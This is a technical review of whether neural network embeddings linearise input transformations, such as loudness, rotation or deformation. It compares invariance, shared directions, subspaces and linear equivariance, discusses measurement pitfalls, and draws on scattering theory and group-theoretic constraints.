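# Do Deep Embeddings Linearise Transformations of Their Inputs?

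## What it means for an embedding to linearise a transformation

A trained neural network f turns an input x, such as a sound recording, a photograph or a sentence, into a vector f(x) called an embedding. The embedding is a list of d numbers, where d is typically between a few hundred and a few thousand. Foundation models, which are networks trained on very broad collections of data, produce embeddings that people reuse for tasks the original training didn't cover. People usually keep the network frozen, compute f(x) for a modest number of labelled examples, and train a small classifier, often a linear one, on those vectors.

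Inputs vary in ways that such a task should ignore. Loudness is a nuisance factor for recognising instruments, as hair colour is for recognising people, though another task may depend entirely on either one. To study a nuisance factor, a researcher picks a transformation Tₛ with an adjustable strength s, where zero strength leaves the input x unchanged, and tracks the embedding f(Tₛx) as s grows. The difference f(Tₛx) − f(x) is the displacement of x, and the path that f(Tₛx) follows is its deformation trajectory. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) processed music excerpts at gains between −40 and +5 decibels. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) reports that a continuous change of hair colour moves each face's embedding along a curve. It also warns that the strengths of different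 transformations have no common unit, so no change of hairstyle is equivalent to a given change of lighting.

For someone using frozen features, the best case is that transforming an input leaves its embedding unchanged. If the embedding does change, the change may be regular enough to undo with linear algebra. For example, a projection might remove one direction, or a matrix might map the embedding of a quiet recording back to that of the loud version. A linear classifier can absorb such corrections into its weights, so the network doesn't need retraining. Researchers say that an embedding like this "linearises" the transformation, but they have used the word for several different properties.

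### Six claims under one word

Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of Learned Representations*, take linearisation to mean that the action of a transformation stays within a low-dimensional subspace. Other researchers look for a single direction or a matrix. The table lists six claims separately.

| Claim | In symbols | What a user can do if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | f(Tₛx) = f(x) | Nothing is necessary |
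| Readout direction | w·f(Tₛx) rises with s for every x | Estimate the strength, at least relative to the untouched input |
| Straight path for each input | f(Tₛx) = f(x) + a(s, x) v(x), with a rising in s | Extrapolate along the path of an input already measured |
| Shared-direction linearity | f(Tₛx) = f(x) + a(s) v | Project out the single direction v |
| Shared low-dimensional subspace | f(Tₛx) − f(x) lies in U for all x and s, where U has far fewer than d dimensions | Project out U |
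| Linear equivariance | f(Tₛx) = Mₛ f(x), with the same Mₛ for every x | Apply the inverse of Mₛ, if it has one |

The formal definitions of invariance and equivariance come from the mathematics of groups, which are sets of transformations that one can compose and undo. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) defines a function as equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as applying some matching transformation to its output, and as invariant if that matching transformation does nothing. Exact invariance in an early layer persists through all later layers, because they receive identical numbers. Approximate invariance may not persist, because a later layer can amplify a small difference.

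The six claims cannot be put in a single order in which each implies the next. Invariance is the limiting case of all the others except the readout, which it rules out because an embedding that never changes contains no information about the strength. Among embeddings that do change, shared-direction linearity is the most demanding claim. It makes every path straight, keeps all displacements on one line, and supplies a readout, because applying Tₛ increases v·f(x) by a(s) times the squared length of v. At each strength, it adds the same vector to every embedding. Adding a constant is not strictly a linear operation, so linear equivariance will here include affine maps, f(Tₛx) = Mₛ f(x) + bₛ.

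An embedding can satisfy some of the other claims without satisfying all of them. If an embedding scales with the amplitude of a sound, so that doubling the amplitude doubles every coordinate, each recording moves along the ray from the origin through its own embedding. That path is straight, but two recordings move in the same direction only if their embeddings are parallel, and the displacements of d recordings with linearly independent embeddings span the whole space. The map from the old embedding to the new one is still linear, since it is multiplication by a number. If no coordinate is negative, as in many networks whose last operation replaces negative values with zero, the sum of the coordinates is also a readout that rises with the volume of every recording.

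Suppose the embeddings lie in a plane and the transformation rotates them about the origin. In a half-turn, a point at distance r from the origin follows an arc of length πr and ends 2r from where it started, so its path is π/2, or about 1.57, times as long as the chord. The map is linear, with M a rotation matrix, and the displacements span at most two dimensions however many inputs there are. Yet no path is straight, and no readout works for all inputs, because the horizontal coordinate increases for a point that starts at the far left of the circle but decreases for one that starts at the far right.

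A spiral staircase is the opposite case. Height increases with every step while the other two coordinates move in a circle. Even if we added a hundred coordinates that varied differently for each input, we could still read the transformation's strength exactly from the height.

Each of these statements must also specify a range of transformation strengths. For a smooth network, a weak enough transformation always produces a nearly straight path, because f(Tₛx) is close to f(x) + s v(x) when s is small. Hénaff and Simoncelli therefore tested intermediate transformations, reasoning that even trivial representations pass when the change is tiny. However, smoothness does not imply that v(x) is the same across inputs.

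Linear equivariance can be just as easy to satisfy if one defines it loosely. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, observe that if a representation f is invertible, some map always takes f(x) to f(Tx), because one can invert f, transform the input, and apply f again. They therefore require the map to be simple, for example linear, because the features usually feed linear classifiers, and they require the same map to work for any input. Even then, a d × d matrix can map any d linearly independent embeddings exactly to any d targets, whatever the network, so only inputs left out of the fit can test whether the same matrix works for any input.

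### How a linear map can fill the space

Suppose that f(Tx) = M f(x) for every x. Subtracting f(x) from both sides gives

f(Tx) − f(x) = M f(x) − f(x) = (M − I) f(x),

where I is the identity matrix. Every displacement is the product of M − I with an embedding, and so lies in the column space of M − I. If the embeddings themselves span all d dimensions, the displacements span that whole column space, and the deformation subspace has exactly as many dimensions as the rank of M − I.

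The rank of M − I can be anything from 0 to d. It is 0 when the embedding is invariant to the transformation. It is 1 when M = I + vuᵀ, which moves every embedding along v by an amount u·f(x) that depends on the input. It is 2 for a rotation in one plane. When M = −I, the rank is d and the displacements, −2f(x), span the whole space, even though the map only flips the sign of each embedding and applying it again undoes the change.

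Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), an ordinary image descriptor, are a less contrived example. HOG divides an image into a grid of cells and records how strongly edges run in each of several orientations within each cell. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that mirroring the image left to right only reorders these numbers, because cells swap places across the middle and symmetric orientations swap within the cells. M is therefore a permutation matrix, and the relation is exact. If the grid has an even number of columns, every number trades places with one partner. A pair with values p and q changes by (q − p, p − q), which is one direction per pair, so M − I has rank d/2. Mirroring can thus displace HOG vectors in half of the available dimensions, even though M only reorders their entries.

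In a sweep over many strengths, a constant term b adds at most one dimension to the subspace at each strength. If strengths add when the transformation is repeated, as decibels of gain do, the maps may take the form Mₛ = exp(sA) for a fixed matrix A. Then Mₛ − I = A(sI + s²A/2 + …), and its columns lie in the column space of A at every strength, so a finer or longer sweep does not keep enlarging the subspace.

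A high-dimensional deformation subspace therefore rules out shared-direction linearity, but not linear equivariance. Projecting out a d-dimensional subspace removes the whole embedding, including the signal. If M is known and invertible, however, M⁻¹f(Tx) recovers the original embedding, and replacing a linear classifier's weights c with M⁻ᵀc (the inverse transpose of M, times c) gives the same scores on transformed inputs as the original classifier gives on clean ones. Unlike projection, this correction requires knowing that the transformation took place and how strong it was. A transformation that destroys information, such as a severe low-pass filter, may also leave M without an inverse.

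### Counting directions

To estimate a deformation subspace, researchers stack the displacements of many inputs as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, which gives a list of perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much of the displacements' total squared length as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. Each squared singular value is the amount captured by its direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the mean row, which makes the squared singular values proportional to the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the components.

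Subtracting the mean before PCA can hide a shift that all the embeddings share. If a transformation at one strength shifts every embedding by the same vector v, the centred rows are all zero and PCA detects no deformation. This problem partly affects how to interpret a result in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), which reports that the leading principal component held only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance of the displacements that context produces in four language models. The paper also reports a mean squared angle of 0.43 to 0.75 square radians between the displacements and their average direction. This corresponds to a typical angle of roughly 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated vectors in so many dimensions would be nearly 90 degrees apart. The paper concludes correctly that the displacements do not reduce to one direction, but they share a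 substantial component that centred PCA leaves out.

Measured displacements rarely have an exact low rank, so researchers report an effective dimension. One recipe counts the principal components necessary for a chosen share of the variance, often 90 per cent; *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a study of brain–computer interfaces, uses 80 per cent. The same study checks its result with the participation ratio,

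(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which needs no threshold. It equals 1 if one direction holds all the variance and M if the variance spreads evenly over M directions, as *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* explains. A third recipe turns the variances into shares that sum to one and takes the exponential of their entropy. It gives small components more say than the participation ratio does, which is why *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies* prefers it for data with a few broad factors and many minor ones.

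Methods of counting dimensions can disagree widely. If one direction holds half the variance and fifty others hold 1 per cent each, the participation ratio is 3.9, the entropy count is 14.1, and reaching 90 per cent of the variance takes 41 components. Before comparing two papers on whether a deformation is "low-dimensional", a reader has to check that they counted in the same way.

### Measuring straightness

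The arc-to-chord ratio is the total length of the steps along a sampled trajectory divided by the distance between its ends. By the triangle inequality, it is never below 1. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) calls this ratio tortuosity and applies it to the path a network's representation takes during training. Sampling more points can only lengthen the measured path, so the paper repeats its tests with some checkpoints left out.

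The turning angle measures how sharply the path through a sequence of embeddings bends. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) computes it for video by taking the step from each frame's embedding to the next and averaging the angles between successive steps over the clip. This differs from the cosine similarity of the embeddings themselves, because a network might give all frames nearly parallel vectors, with cosines close to 1, while the path through them zigzags. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so angles well under 90 degrees indicate a path that tends to keep its direction.

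Turning angles depend heavily on step size. Four equal steps round the half-circle turn by 45 degrees at each corner, and eighteen steps turn by only 10, while the arc-to-chord ratio hardly changes, from 1.53 to 1.57. Noise increases the angles. If the steps are so fine that independent noise in each embedding is much larger than the real movement, each step partly reverses the one before it, and in high dimensions the average angle approaches 120 degrees even when the underlying path is straight.

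### Correlation and explained variance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each of two sets of variables so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. When one set contains only the strength s, CCA finds the direction w for which w·f(Tₛx) correlates most strongly with s. Ordinary linear regression gives the same direction. Many researchers replace s with its rank, so that only the order of the strengths matters.

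A high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Deng and colleagues warn that CCA can reach a correlation of 1 with any set of paths that rise steadily along some direction, such as the spiral staircase, whatever the paths do in other directions. CCA maximises correlation without accounting for how much variance the chosen direction explains, a limitation that *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction* also stresses.

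Overfitting is the other danger. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* examined 100 analyses from 31 neuroimaging publications, most of them with fewer than ten samples per feature. The number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlations quite well (R-squared of 0.83). In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, with about 1.3 subjects per variable, the two leading correlations were 0.99 and 0.98 on the data used to fit them and about zero on held-out data. A sweep of twenty strengths on a single input is an extreme case. It gives only twenty points, and in a 512-dimensional space some direction will order any twenty points in general position perfectly by strength.

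R-squared measures how much of a movement a fitted map accounts for, and everything depends on the baseline. The textbook baseline is the mean of the targets. Suppose that inputs differ from one another far more than the transformation moves any of them, so that the displacements make up 1 per cent of the total squared variation. A map that predicts no movement at all then scores 0.99. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, avoid this by defining

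R² = (RSS₀ − RSS) / RSS₀,

where RSS is the squared error of the map on held-out inputs and RSS₀ is the squared error of assuming that nothing changed. Zero means no better than "no change", and a negative value means that the map did worse on new inputs than no map at all.

They use R² to compare a model's internal vectors for the same texts or images under two different prompts. They fit increasingly flexible maps: a translation, a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling, separate scaling of each axis, any affine map, and finally a small neural network. A translation is shared-direction linearity at a single strength, and an affine map is linear equivariance in its broad form, so the gain in R² from the first to the second shows how much of the movement is linear but not a common shift. Deng and colleagues use R² for the squared rank correlation between a readout and the transformation's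 strength, which can be near 1 even when the readout accounts for almost none of the movement.

### Readouts and displacements

A readout direction w and a displacement v are easy to confuse because both are lists of d numbers. The displacement is the change in the embedding when the factor changes. The readout direction contains the weights used to estimate the factor from the embedding's coordinates, and for a good estimate, these weights must also cancel the effects of anything else that changes those coordinates.

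*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-dimensional example that applies directly to embeddings. Two conditions have means (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), so switching from the first to the second moves the data by (3, 0), entirely along the first coordinate. Around each mean, the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear readout has weights proportional to (1, 2). The second coordinate holds no information about the condition by itself, but its noise is negatively correlated with the noise in the first, so adding it helps cancel that noise. The readout has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone.

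Suppose the condition is a nuisance and someone tries to remove it by projecting out the readout direction, (1, 2). This removes only (0.6, 1.2) from the displacement (3, 0). The remaining (2.4, −1.2) has 89 per cent of the original length, and the two conditions still lie about 2.6 standard deviations apart along the one remaining direction. Projecting out the displacement direction, (1, 0), instead leaves only the second coordinate, where the two means coincide.

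Haufe and colleagues also derive a conversion. If the columns of W are readouts, the corresponding displacement patterns are the columns of

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data and Σₛ that of the values the readouts produce. For a single readout the pattern is simply proportional to Σₓw. In the example, multiplying the covariance matrix of the scatter by (1, 2) gives (0.42, 0), back on the first axis, and the distance between the two means only adds to that first coordinate. The readout and the pattern are parallel when w is an eigenvector of Σₓ, for instance when the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues remark that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels. The weights that CCA returns are readouts too, and *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* computes the patterns from them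 in a separate step. Even a correct pattern is an average over the data, though, and single inputs may move in quite different directions.

### Which coordinates count

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode meaningful features as directions in their internal vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which changes of coordinates they treat as mere changes of description. They start by contrasting displacements with readouts. If every embedding h is re-expressed as h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed vector, then a displacement v becomes Av, because it is the difference between two embeddings and t cancels. A readout wᵀh must keep the same values up to a constant, so w becomes A⁻ᵀw.

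In the brain-recording example, stretching the second coordinate by a factor of ten leaves the displacement at (3, 0) and changes the readout from (1, 2) to (1, 0.2). Their dot product is 3 in both cases, but the angle between them falls from 63 degrees to 11, although only the units have changed.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts readouts into displacements consistently under all such coordinate changes is the useless one that sends every readout to zero. Any coordinate change that leaves a readout w unchanged would also have to leave its matching displacement unchanged. But these changes can stretch and shear the space in any way that does not affect w, and only the zero vector is unchanged by all of them. Choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and right angles, supplies the missing rule. The same requirement arises for robot-control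 models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where pushing a representation along the direction of a linear probe assumes that both lie in the same space.

The choice of coordinates also affects measurements. Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by which coordinate changes preserve them. Any invertible affine change preserves exact rank, the span of a set of vectors and CCA correlations. Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling also preserve angles, cosine similarities, the participation ratio and the leading principal subspace, but stretching one axis relative to another does not. Even uniform scaling changes lengths and distances.

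Affine changes of coordinates don't affect whether any of the six claims in the table holds. Straight lines stay straight, shared directions stay shared, and M becomes AMA⁻¹, where A is the linear part of the change, so the rank of M − I stays the same. But most of the measures researchers use to test the claims can change. For example, the displacements with a participation ratio of 3.9 have a ratio of 51 in coordinates that equalise their variances. Compressing the plane of the half-turn in the direction perpendicular to one input's chord can bring that input's arc-to-chord ratio arbitrarily close to 1.

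Which changes of coordinates to allow depends partly on how the embedding will be used. A linear classifier without regularisation can absorb any invertible linear change into its weights, so its user has no reason to prefer one set of coordinates. Ordinary lengths matter if the classifier is trained with a penalty on the squared size of its weights, a common guard against overfitting, and angles matter if the embedding is searched by cosine similarity. Sometimes the architecture determines which changes to allow. Standard attention in a transformer compares vectors called queries and keys only through their dot products. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every output unchanged, so Yao and colleagues conclude that the angles between keys are not a property of the function the network computes.

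They also consider the objection that training produces one particular network, and that its geometry is a fact about the network one actually has. They accept this, but reply that anyone who generalises from that geometry must first show that it is stable across training runs. For a user with a single frozen model, the objection largely holds. A projection acts in the model's output coordinates, so an effective dimension measured in those coordinates is a fair guide to how much the projection would have to remove. A claim that audio models in general spread loudness over forty dimensions is broader, and requires either a measure that does not depend on the coordinates or evidence from several training runs.

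## Theory: when straight paths and linear maps are possible

A weak enough transformation moves the embedding of a smooth network along a nearly straight path, and calculus limits how far the path can stray from the line. If f is smooth and Tₛx varies smoothly with s, then

f(Tₛx) = f(x) + s v(x) + r(s, x), where ‖r(s, x)‖ ≤ K s²/2.

Here v(x) is the velocity at which the embedding starts to move, and K is the largest acceleration (second derivative) anywhere on the path up to strength s. Halving s halves the linear term but divides the bound on the error r by four, so the linear term dominates when the transformation is weak. That leaves open how large s can become before the path bends, and whether v(x) points the same way for different inputs.

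### How far the straight part reaches

The error stays below a fraction ε of the linear term as long as s is at most 2ε‖v(x)‖/K. The acceleration can come from the network bending the path, and also from the input, which may already be moving along a curve. For example, sliding a picture of stripes sideways makes each pixel alternate between bright and dark. If the stripes repeat every 80 pixels, a straight-line prediction of a one-pixel shift is off by about 4 per cent of the predicted change in pixel values. If they repeat every 8 pixels, the error is about 39 per cent. These errors are already present in the raw pixels, so a network that preserves fine detail also has a short linear range.

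Loudness is an easier case. Many audio networks take as input the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so a change in gain adds the same constant to every entry. The input therefore moves in a straight line, in the same direction for every recording, and any curvature in the embedding's path comes from the network.

Many networks are built from linear layers and units that replace negative values with zero. These networks are piecewise linear rather than smooth, because they divide the input space into regions and apply one affine map in each. As an input moves along a straight line, its embedding also follows an exactly straight line until the input crosses into another region, where the embedding may abruptly change direction.

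Even when each input's embedding follows a straight path, the direction can differ between inputs. By the chain rule, this direction is v(x) = J(x) t(x), where t(x) is the direction in which the input starts to move and J(x) is the matrix of the network's derivatives at x. Both t(x) and J(x) can vary with x. For gain changes on a log spectrogram, only J(x) varies. If a purely linear network takes the waveform as input, a change in amplitude makes only t(x) vary, because scaling moves each waveform in its own direction.

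Small changes can still reveal a good deal about large ones. Suppose strengths add when the transformation is repeated, as decibels do. The velocity at strength s is then v(Tₛx), the starting velocity of the already transformed input, and so

f(Tₛx) − f(x) = ∫₀ˢ v(Tᵤx) du.

If v lies in a subspace U for every input, including heavily transformed ones, then every displacement lies in U, however large. Similarly, if v(x) = A f(x) with the same matrix A for every input, solving the differential equation gives f(Tₛx) = exp(sA) f(x), which is linear equivariance at every strength. An experiment that applies small changes only to clean inputs can't support either conclusion.

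### An embedding built to tolerate deformation

In *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat (2011) constructed an embedding and proved a limit on how far a deformation of the input can move the output. The embedding uses fixed filters and needs no training.

The design addresses a weakness in a simpler representation, the absolute values of a signal's Fourier coefficients. Shifting the signal changes only the phases of the coefficients, so their absolute values are invariant to shifts, but they are not stable under stretching. A 1 per cent stretch moves a component at 100 hertz by 1 hertz and one at 10,000 hertz by 100 hertz. Mallat shows that the resulting change in the absolute values grows in proportion to the frequency, so no single constant can bound it across all frequencies. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) finds the same instability in registration, which shifts every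 image to a common reference point before comparing them.

The scattering transform avoids this in four steps:

1. Convolve the signal with wavelets, which are short waves at many scales and orientations. High-frequency wavelets respond to proportionally wider bands, so a 1 per cent stretch moves a component by the same small share of its band at any frequency.
2. Take the absolute value of each result, which discards the phase and leaves a slowly varying envelope. Without this step, averaging would give zero, because a wavelet's positive and negative parts cancel.
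3. Average each envelope over a window of width 2ᴶ. The average hardly changes when the signal shifts by much less than the window.
4. Averaging loses the detail within each envelope, so put the envelopes through the same steps again, and repeat.

If two tones fall in the same band, for instance, their envelope beats at the difference between their frequencies, and the second round of wavelets detects the beat. Mallat reports that classification systems stop after three rounds.

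Let a deformation move the content at position u by τ(u), and let x_τ be the deformed signal. A translation-invariant embedding Φ is stable in Mallat's sense if

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_τ)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ (sup |∇τ| + sup |Hτ|).

The gradient ∇τ measures how much the deformation stretches or turns the signal locally, and the second derivative Hτ measures how unevenly it does so. The size of τ does not appear in the bound, because a uniform shift leaves the representation unchanged. Mallat's main theorem establishes stability to smooth deformations for scattering with a finite window, where a shift does change the representation somewhat. For the averaging step alone, that change is at most a constant times ‖x‖ 2⁻ᴶ sup |τ|.

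The bound limits how far an embedding moves, but not in which direction. A path can satisfy it while curling like the spiral staircase, and the embeddings of two inputs can satisfy it while moving at right angles to each other. *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification* (2014) proposes using the stability to remove deformations by linearly projecting out the span of an image's deformed versions. How much signal survives depends on the dimension of that span, which the bound does not limit. The same paper notes that deformations form an infinite-dimensional group, and that a classifier of handwritten digits should ignore only the deformations that occur within a digit's class.

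The bound gives little information about large deformations. Scattering preserves length, so two embeddings of length ‖x‖ are at most 2‖x‖ apart, and the inequality adds nothing once C times the bracket exceeds 2. The theory also assumes mild deformations. Mallat requires |∇τ| to be at most 1/2 in the averaging step, and *Diffusion Scattering Transforms on Graphs* (2018) states the stability condition for gradients below 1. *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* (2022) considers less smooth deformations, but it also defines stability for those close to the identity. Rotating an image by an angle θ gives a gradient of size 2 sin(θ/2), which reaches 1/2 at 29 degrees and 1 at 60 degrees.

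Scattering responds exactly linearly to some large transformations, for reasons unrelated to this bound. In the fully translation-invariant version, doubling a signal's amplitude doubles every coefficient, so the embedding moves along a straight line from the origin, in a direction that depends on the signal. Rotating an image by one of the angles in the wavelet set only reorders the coefficients, much as mirroring does for HOG. Trained networks also have averaging steps, and Hénaff and Simoncelli straightened the paths of the image classifier VGG by making its pooling smoother.

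### What composition demands of the matrices

Suppose a group of transformations acts on the inputs, and each transformation g has a matrix with f(gx) = M_g f(x). Applying h and then g gives M_g M_h f(x), while applying the combined transformation gh gives M_gh f(x). Hence

M_gh = M_g M_h,

at least on the space that the embeddings span. Mathematicians call such a family of matrices a representation of the group. A researcher who fits a separate matrix at each strength may get a good fit every time and still violate this rule. The matrix for a 30-degree rotation, applied three times, should match the one for 90 degrees.

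The rule severely restricts shared-direction linearity. Adding two vectors gives the same result in either order, but rotating an image about its centre and then shifting it gives a different image from shifting it first. If each operation only added a fixed vector to the embedding, the two resulting images would have to have the same embedding. Linear equivariance avoids this problem because it represents each operation as a matrix, and the product of two matrices can depend on their order.

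If strengths add, shared-direction linearity also requires a(s + t) = a(s) + a(t), which for a continuous response makes a(s) proportional to s. Each extra 10 decibels must then move the embedding the same distance. An embedding with bounded values can do this only over a limited range of strengths. Embeddings scaled to unit length, as those of the image-and-text model CLIP usually are, can't follow a straight path, because a line meets a sphere in at most two points. The bend may be negligible over a short range, since an arc of 30 degrees is only about 1.2 per cent longer than its chord.

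Rotation in the image plane is stricter still, since 360 degrees brings the image back to where it began. If a(s) is proportional to s and a(360°) = 0, then a is zero throughout, and the embedding must be invariant. Linear equivariance allows more. If the matrices vary continuously with the angle, each path is a sum of circular motions at whole-number frequencies:

f(T_θx) = c₀ + Σₖ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ).

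The vectors c₀, aₖ and bₖ depend on the input, and each frequency adds at most two dimensions to that input's path.

Many nuisance transformations, such as low-pass filtering, do not form groups because they cannot be undone. If two applications are equivalent to a single stronger one, the matrices representing them must still compose. *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013) argues more generally that invariance to a small group is usually too weak, because far more of the variation in real signals lies outside the group than within it.

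### Why orientation resists a subspace of its own

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) prove in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* that an encoder must be discontinuous if it keeps an object's identity in one set of coordinates and its orientation in another. The result also covers translations and many other image transformations. Such a separation would be convenient because projecting out the orientation coordinates would leave identity intact.

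Symmetric shapes force a discontinuity in any encoder whose orientation code rotates exactly with the image. Suppose the code is a point on a circle, and rotating any image by θ moves its point by θ. If an almost equilateral triangle is rotated by 120 degrees, its code must move a third of the way round the circle. As the triangle approaches a perfect equilateral one, the original and rotated images become identical, but their codes remain 120 degrees apart, so the encoder has to jump. A continuous network can only approximate this jump with a very steep change, which makes its embedding hypersensitive near symmetric shapes.

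Letting the orientation code shrink to zero as a shape becomes symmetric removes the jump, but it also removes the difference between an equilateral triangle pointing up and one pointing down. To tell those apart, the embedding needs a second plane, in which a rotation by θ turns the code by 3θ. A square needs a plane in which the code turns by 4θ, and so on for other symmetries. Together, these planes give the sum of circular motions in the previous formula. Bouchacourt and colleagues likewise recommend operators that may act on the whole embedding instead of a reserved part of it.

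The obstruction applies to a compact orientation code that works identically for every shape. A continuous embedding can still confine all rotational displacements to a shared subspace, if that subspace is large enough to contain planes for enough frequencies. But the lengths and relative phases of the vectors in those planes also carry information about shape, so projecting out the planes removes that information along with the orientation.

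### Does 3D rotation need a deeper network?

Turning an object in depth brings hidden surfaces into view. Two objects may look identical from the front and different from behind. Then f(x) is the same for both but f(Tx) differs, so no map, linear or otherwise, can predict f(Tx) from f(x). *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (Lyu, Liu and Yan, 2026) excludes such ambiguity by rendering scans of asymmetric objects and checking that no two rotations produce the same image. Even then, the paper argues, a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image through a fixed number of attention layers, can't represent 3D rotation linearly in a single pass.

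They ask for an encoder E with E(g·I) = ρ(g) E(I) for every rotation g and image I. The matrices ρ(g) must be invertible and compose as the rotations do, and only the identity rotation may map to the identity matrix. They link this requirement to the word problem for a group, which is to decide whether a given list of group elements g₁, …, g_N multiplies to the identity.

The difficulty of the word problem depends on how much the order of multiplication matters. Shifts of an image commute, while rotations and shifts in the plane together form a group that is non-commutative but "solvable", meaning that it can be broken into a finite series of commuting stages. The group of 3D rotations is not solvable. It contains A₅, a finite non-solvable group made up of the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself. Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem for any finite non-solvable group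 is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve with depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision fall within TC0, a class of circuits with constant depth. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it.

The reduction runs as follows. Start from an image I₀ with embedding z₀ and apply N rotations to get I_N. An encoder that meets the definition must output

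z_N = ρ(g_N) … ρ(g₁) z₀.

Since ρ preserves the group's structure, Lyu and colleagues conclude that computing z_N is at least as hard as multiplying the N rotations. A constant-depth transformer that computed z_N would solve an NC1-complete problem, which would contradict the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the encoder never receives the list of rotations. A valid reduction must convert a list g₁, …, g_N into an input for the encoder without computing the product of the rotations. Here the input is the image I_N, and drawing it requires the object's final orientation, which is that product. According to the proof itself, the encoder observes only the final state, yet the argument still treats computing the whole product as the encoder's work. The image does not grow with N, and N cannot be recovered from it, because an object turned once by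 30 degrees looks the same as one that reached that orientation after a thousand turns.

A small counterexample contradicts the theorem. Applying the 60 icosahedral rotations to one asymmetric object gives 60 distinct images. The encoder compares its input with 60 stored templates, one for each image, and outputs 60 numbers, with a one for the matching template and zeros elsewhere. Any rotation in the group permutes the images and therefore the coordinates. The permutation matrices compose as the rotations do, and only the identity rotation leaves every coordinate in place. The 60 comparisons can run in parallel, so a shallow network is enough.

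For the full group of 3D rotations, an encoder could output the nine entries of the object's orientation matrix. Rotating the object by g multiplies this matrix by g, which acts linearly on its entries. Estimating orientation from an image may be hard to learn, especially across many objects, but it doesn't get harder as the object undergoes more rotations. The word problem would limit a network that had to compute the final embedding from I₀ and the list of rotations, but it doesn't determine whether image embeddings can be linearly equivariant.

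Even if the reduction were sound, the finite-group theorem would not cover the paper's benchmark. The benchmark uses rotations of 30 degrees about three perpendicular axes, and the group these generate contains no copy of A₅, although Lyu and colleagues assert that it does. Every entry in the group's matrices has the form a + b√3 with a and b rational, so the sum of each matrix's diagonal does too. A₅ contains a rotation by 72 degrees, whose diagonal sum is (1 + √5)/2 about any axis, and no number of the form a + b√3 equals that. The paper's measurements, in which repeatedly applied linear maps become inaccurate faster for 3D rotations than for shifts, do not depend on the theorem.

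### Additive embeddings and new combinations

A result from February 2026 points the other way, towards linear structure as a necessity. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what an embedding must look like if classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts are to work on all of them. With k two-valued concepts, such as cat or dog and indoors or outdoors, there are 2ᵏ combinations. The encoder is fixed, and gradient descent trains one linear classifier per concept on a permitted subset. They impose three conditions:

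- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some region of the embedding space receives exactly those labels.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted subset label all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** retraining on a different permitted subset leaves the predicted probabilities for every input unchanged.

The permitted subsets can be either all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or those that consist of one anchor combination and the k variants that differ from it in a single concept. Under either rule, Uselis and colleagues prove that every embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing one concept moves the embedding in a direction perpendicular to the change caused by any other.

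The proof uses the known result that, on separable data with logistic loss, gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the widest margin. This classifier's weight vector is parallel to the shortest segment between the convex hulls of the two classes. In an anchor-and-variants subset, only one example has the changed value of concept i, so that example must lie exactly on the margin. Any combination of concept values can be that single example in some permitted subset, and stability requires the classifier to be the same for every such subset. Every embedding therefore scores exactly +1 or −1 for concept i, whatever the values of its other concepts.

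The shortest segment joins that lone example to a weighted average of the other examples. Comparing two subsets whose anchors differ only in concept i shows that this average puts all its weight on the anchor. The segment therefore joins two embeddings that differ only in concept i. Changing this concept from 0 to 1 always adds the same vector, 2wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖², where wᵢ is the classifier's weight vector. Changing another concept j leaves the score for i unchanged, so wᵢ and wⱼ are perpendicular.

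If the conditions hold, the readout and the displacement are parallel, whereas in the example from Haufe and colleagues they were 63 degrees apart. Projecting out the classifier's weight vector would then remove one concept completely and leave the others intact. Conversely, additive embeddings with perpendicular displacements satisfy all three conditions.

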